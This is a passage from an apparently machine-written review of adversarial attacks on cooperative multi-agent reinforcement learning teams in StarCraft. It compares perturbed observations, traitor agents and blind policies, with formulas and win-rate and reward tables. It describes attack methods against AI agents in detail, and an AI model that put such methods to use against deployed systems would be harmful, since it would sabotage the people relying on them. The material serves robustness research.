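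A larger team offers protection only if the number of attacked agents stays fixed. When Guo and colleagues altered observations by at most 0.05, the eleven-Marine teams won less often than the five-unit teams, with win rates of 0% versus 9% for QMIX and 31% versus 66% for MAPPO.

Large battles also give the attacker longer observations to alter. *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2025) lists 285 numbers per unit on 27m_vs_30m and 105 on 10m_vs_11m, compared with 80 on 2s3z. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that small changes to many inputs add up when a network behaves almost linearly. If so, a Marine among 27 may be easier to steer than a Stalker among five, though it matters less to the team.

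### How the teammates respond

Liu and colleagues argue that the weakness lies in the other units, because training methods like QMIX don't prepare agents for a teammate that behaves abnormally. One agent's behavior can then give the others' networks inputs unlike those in their training, which makes their outputs unreliable. The attacker doesn't alter any observations. On the 3m map, it controls one of three Marines, and the other two receive accurate information about an unfamiliar battle.

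The aim, as they write it, is to maximise

$$\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\!\left(p(a_t^{-m} \mid a_t^{m}, s_t)\,\|\,p(a_t^{-m} \mid a_t^{*m}, s_t)\right).$$

Here $m$ is the controlled Marine, $a^m$ its normal action, $a^{*m}$ the attacker's action and $a^{-m}$ the teammates' actions. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical. The attacker looks for actions that most change how the teammates behave.

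They tried four ways of choosing when and how to interfere. The random attack interferes at random steps. The timed attack interferes when the Marine strongly prefers one action to another. The counterfactual attack trains a policy on the formula above, and the zero-sum attack trains one to minimise the team's reward, much like OW in 2020. The table gives the percentage of battles the QMIX team won when the attacker had white-box access. Without an attack, the team won 95.5%.

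| Share of steps attacked | Random | Timed | Counterfactual | Zero-sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25% | 32 | 18 | 19 | 21 |
| 50% | 6.5 | 0 | 6 | 5 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The counterfactual attack is the only one that directly aims to confuse the teammates, so it should have outperformed the others if their confusion caused most of the harm. Instead, it did about as well as the timed attack at 25% and worse at 50%. Liu and colleagues think the attack is weakened by errors in their model of the teammates that build up over several steps, and they may be right.

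The reported loss of reward ranges from 33% to 89.6% across three tasks. The 33% loss comes from a task without fighting, in which three agents trained with MADDPG try to cover three landmarks. In StarCraft, the timed attack reduced the team's reward by 84% with white-box access and by 89.6% with black-box access.

The loss of one fighter could account for nearly all of the drop in reward on 3m. By the square law, two Marines fighting three kill 0.76 of an enemy before they die. With 45 health points per Marine and SMAC's bonuses for kills and victory, that earns about 42 of a possible 365 points, a loss of 88%. The match with the observed loss is partly luck, because the same calculation gives a reward of about 6.4 on 2s3z, where the attacked team still scored 9.38 in 2020. But the 3m result gives no reason to think that confused teammates also contributed.

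The replays offer some support for both views. In most of the attacks, the Marine leaves, waits until its teammates are dead, and then walks into the enemy. Under the counterfactual attack, it sometimes draws a teammate into starting a fight and then runs away, which matches the occasional luring that Lin and colleagues saw in 2020. In one of the particle tasks, an agent abandoned its post and its partner carried on as before, failing because it didn't react rather than because it was confused.

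Andam and colleagues attack cooperation more directly, and by default they alter every agent's observation. In their example, units in SMAC win by jointly shooting the weakest enemy, so an attacker would gain by making each unit see a different enemy as the weakest. If two enemies have 0.45 and 0.50 of their health left, a change of 0.05 per feature is enough to make one Marine see their order reversed while another still sees the true order. Splitting the team's fire can greatly delay its first kill. A Marine does 6 points of damage per shot, so ten Marines firing at one enemy kill it with their first volley, but if they fire at ten different enemies they need eight volleys to kill any of them.

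Their attack, Misalign, doesn't select targets for the units, however. It uses the fact that teammates see much of the same battle. The attacker records the team's observations and trains a network $f_\theta$ to predict each agent's observation $o_i$ from the others', $o_{-i}$. It then looks for perturbations $\delta$, no larger than a fixed cap, that make this prediction as bad as possible:

$$\max_{\delta}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\left\lVert f_\theta(o_{-i}+\delta_{-i}) - (o_i+\delta_i)\right\rVert^2.$$

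The attacker doesn't need access to actions, rewards or network parameters, and 1,000 recorded steps were often sufficient. On 10m_vs_11m the attack did nearly the same damage as a white-box attack. Andam and colleagues report returns, not win rates, so their results don't fit in the opening table.

These results show that attacks which ignore the agents' decisions can still damage a team, but not that disagreement causes the damage. Perturbations that make observations hard to predict also make them unusual, and unusual inputs can mislead a network even when it controls a lone agent. Another of their attacks also casts doubt on disagreement as the cause. It tries to create disagreement by pushing the agents' observations in mutually perpendicular directions without reading them, but on three of six StarCraft maps it barely beat random noise. A better test would give every unit the same false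 picture, so that the units agree on the wrong target.

Misalign stayed effective when it altered the observations of at least half the agents, but Andam and colleagues don't claim the same for a single victim in a large team. Their evidence therefore applies more to the whole-team attacks than to the 2020 result, where four units saw the battle correctly.

*Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game* (2023) gives a reason to treat the two kinds of attack together: false observations harm a team only through the actions they cause. In its tests, teams trained against hostile actions also withstood false observations, but the reverse was not true. ROMANCE's failure against the 2020 attack shows that training against hostile actions doesn't always protect a team from false observations.

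### Battles that a team can win without looking

How far a team falls may depend on the benchmark. In *SMACv2*, Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022) trained "blind" policies that received only the time step and the agent's identity, so they could do little more than replay a fixed sequence of actions. Blind MAPPO teams did as well as MAPPO teams with normal observations on 2s3z, 3s5z, 1c3s5z and bane_vs_bane. They did much worse on 8m_vs_9m and 27m_vs_30m but still won often. There were only four maps, including corridor and 5m_vs_6m, where no blind policy learned to play well.

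An agent can play an ordinary SMAC battle without using its observations because the battle begins with the same units in the same places and contains little randomness. A Stalker that played this way would be immune to every attack on its observations and could still help its team win on 2s3z, but it could not notice that a teammate had run away.

The 2020 result shows that a network can come to depend on information it could have done without. If the Stalker's network had learned to ignore its input, no perturbation could have changed its action. The success of blind policies doesn't mean that ordinary teams ignore their observations, because the blind policies were trained separately. Ellis and colleagues also tried blind QMIX teams only on maps that blind MAPPO teams hadn't fully solved, so they didn't test blind QMIX on 2s3z.

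Ellis and colleagues also hid all the observations and the state, and trained a network to predict QMIX's team value from the time step. Its error was 5% to 10% of the average value for most of a battle and about 15% at worst, so they conclude that the hidden features add little to the estimate. That is true of the team's total value, but the choice of action depends on much smaller differences. If the total is 10, an error of 5% is 0.5, while one lost shot may change the value by only 0.1. The time step can therefore be enough to estimate roughly how well a battle is going, but not to choose which enemy to shoot.

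The opening table doesn't support the explanation that teams are vulnerable because their maps demand a lot of their observations. If that were the cause, teams should hold up better under attack on maps that a blind team can win. Blind teams do well on both 2s3z and 3s5z, but the attacked teams fell to 0% and 32% on those maps, while the team on 27m_vs_30m kept half its wins under the 2020 attack.

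Fixed starting positions might also make teams brittle by giving them too narrow a range of experience, which would fit Liu and colleagues' account of unfamiliar inputs. Lee and colleagues' results on SMACv2, where units and positions vary between battles, allow a rough test. When FGSM altered one unit's observation, ordinary QMIX teams lost 36%, 51% and 29% of their usual wins with the three SMACv2 races, compared with 40% on 2s3z, where starting positions are fixed. More varied training battles therefore gave no obvious protection against this weak attack. Whether they protect against the stronger attacks remains an open question.

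### What the win rate hides

Teams with a win rate of zero can lose narrowly or badly. On 2s3z, a team that kills four enemies and leaves the fifth with a single health point earns about 15.9 of the 20 available points and still loses. The team in the 2020 attack scored 9.38, a clear defeat but not a rout. Zhou and Liu's attack on two units also reduced the QMIX team's win rate on 3s5z to zero, with an average reward of 12.70.

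The win rate also exaggerates small differences in strength. When battles hardly vary, a slightly weaker team may lose nearly all of them. The 2020 attack reduced its team's reward by 53%, Zhou and Liu's attack on 2s3z reduced it by 14%, and the re-run of the 2020 attack reduced it by between 13% and 32% on the four larger maps. The studies still disagree when compared by reward, so the choice of measure explains why the zero win rate looks so dramatic but not why other attacks did less harm.

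Reward also gives a fairer comparison between one victim and a whole team. Guo and colleagues tested both on the same teams, using untargeted FGSM with a cap of 0.05 per feature for the whole-team test. They don't state outright that every unit received false observations, but Chen and colleagues describe the method that way, and Guo and colleagues' replays show the whole team acting chaotically. Each cell gives the percentage of battles won, the reward and the number of enemies killed.

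| Team and map | No attack | False observations for every unit | One traitor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| QMIX, 2s3z | 97 / 19.74 / 4.94 | 9 / 11.85 / 1.69 | 0 / 10.07 / 1.34 |
| QMIX, 11m | 100 / 20.00 / 11.00 | 0 / 9.76 / 5.53 | 6 / 9.88 / 4.81 |
| MAPPO, 2s3z | 100 / 20.00 / 5.00 | 66 / 17.91 / 4.25 | 0 / 11.59 / 2.13 |
| MAPPO, 11m | 100 / 20.00 / 11.00 | 31 / 14.62 / 8.66 | 0 / 10.53 / 6.31 |

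Guo and colleagues write that false observations cut the win rates of both kinds of team to below 15%, but their figures show this only for QMIX. For the QMIX teams, one fully hostile unit did about as much harm as small errors in every unit's observations. Those errors come from an untargeted attack, which only pushes units off their best actions, whereas the hostile unit picks the most harmful actions.

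The MAPPO rows separate two weaknesses that the 2020 attack exploits together. On 2s3z, the MAPPO team won two thirds of its battles when given false observations, but none when it had a traitor. Its networks were harder to mislead, but the team was no better at surviving a traitor. The agents' networks have the same structure under both methods, so Guo and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from training.

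A small fall in win rate can mean that the victim's network resisted the perturbation, or that the team coped with a misled victim. On the larger maps, Chen and colleagues' tests suggest that the team coped, since taking direct control of one unit did little more harm than giving it false observations. Zhou and Liu did not test direct control, so either explanation could account for their 52% on 2s3z.

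The experiments don't separate the effect of losing a fighter from the effect of disturbing its teammates. In the 2020 replays, the Stalker left the fight and sometimes drew teammates away with it, but no test removed the Stalker from that same team to measure how much of the loss its absence alone would cause.
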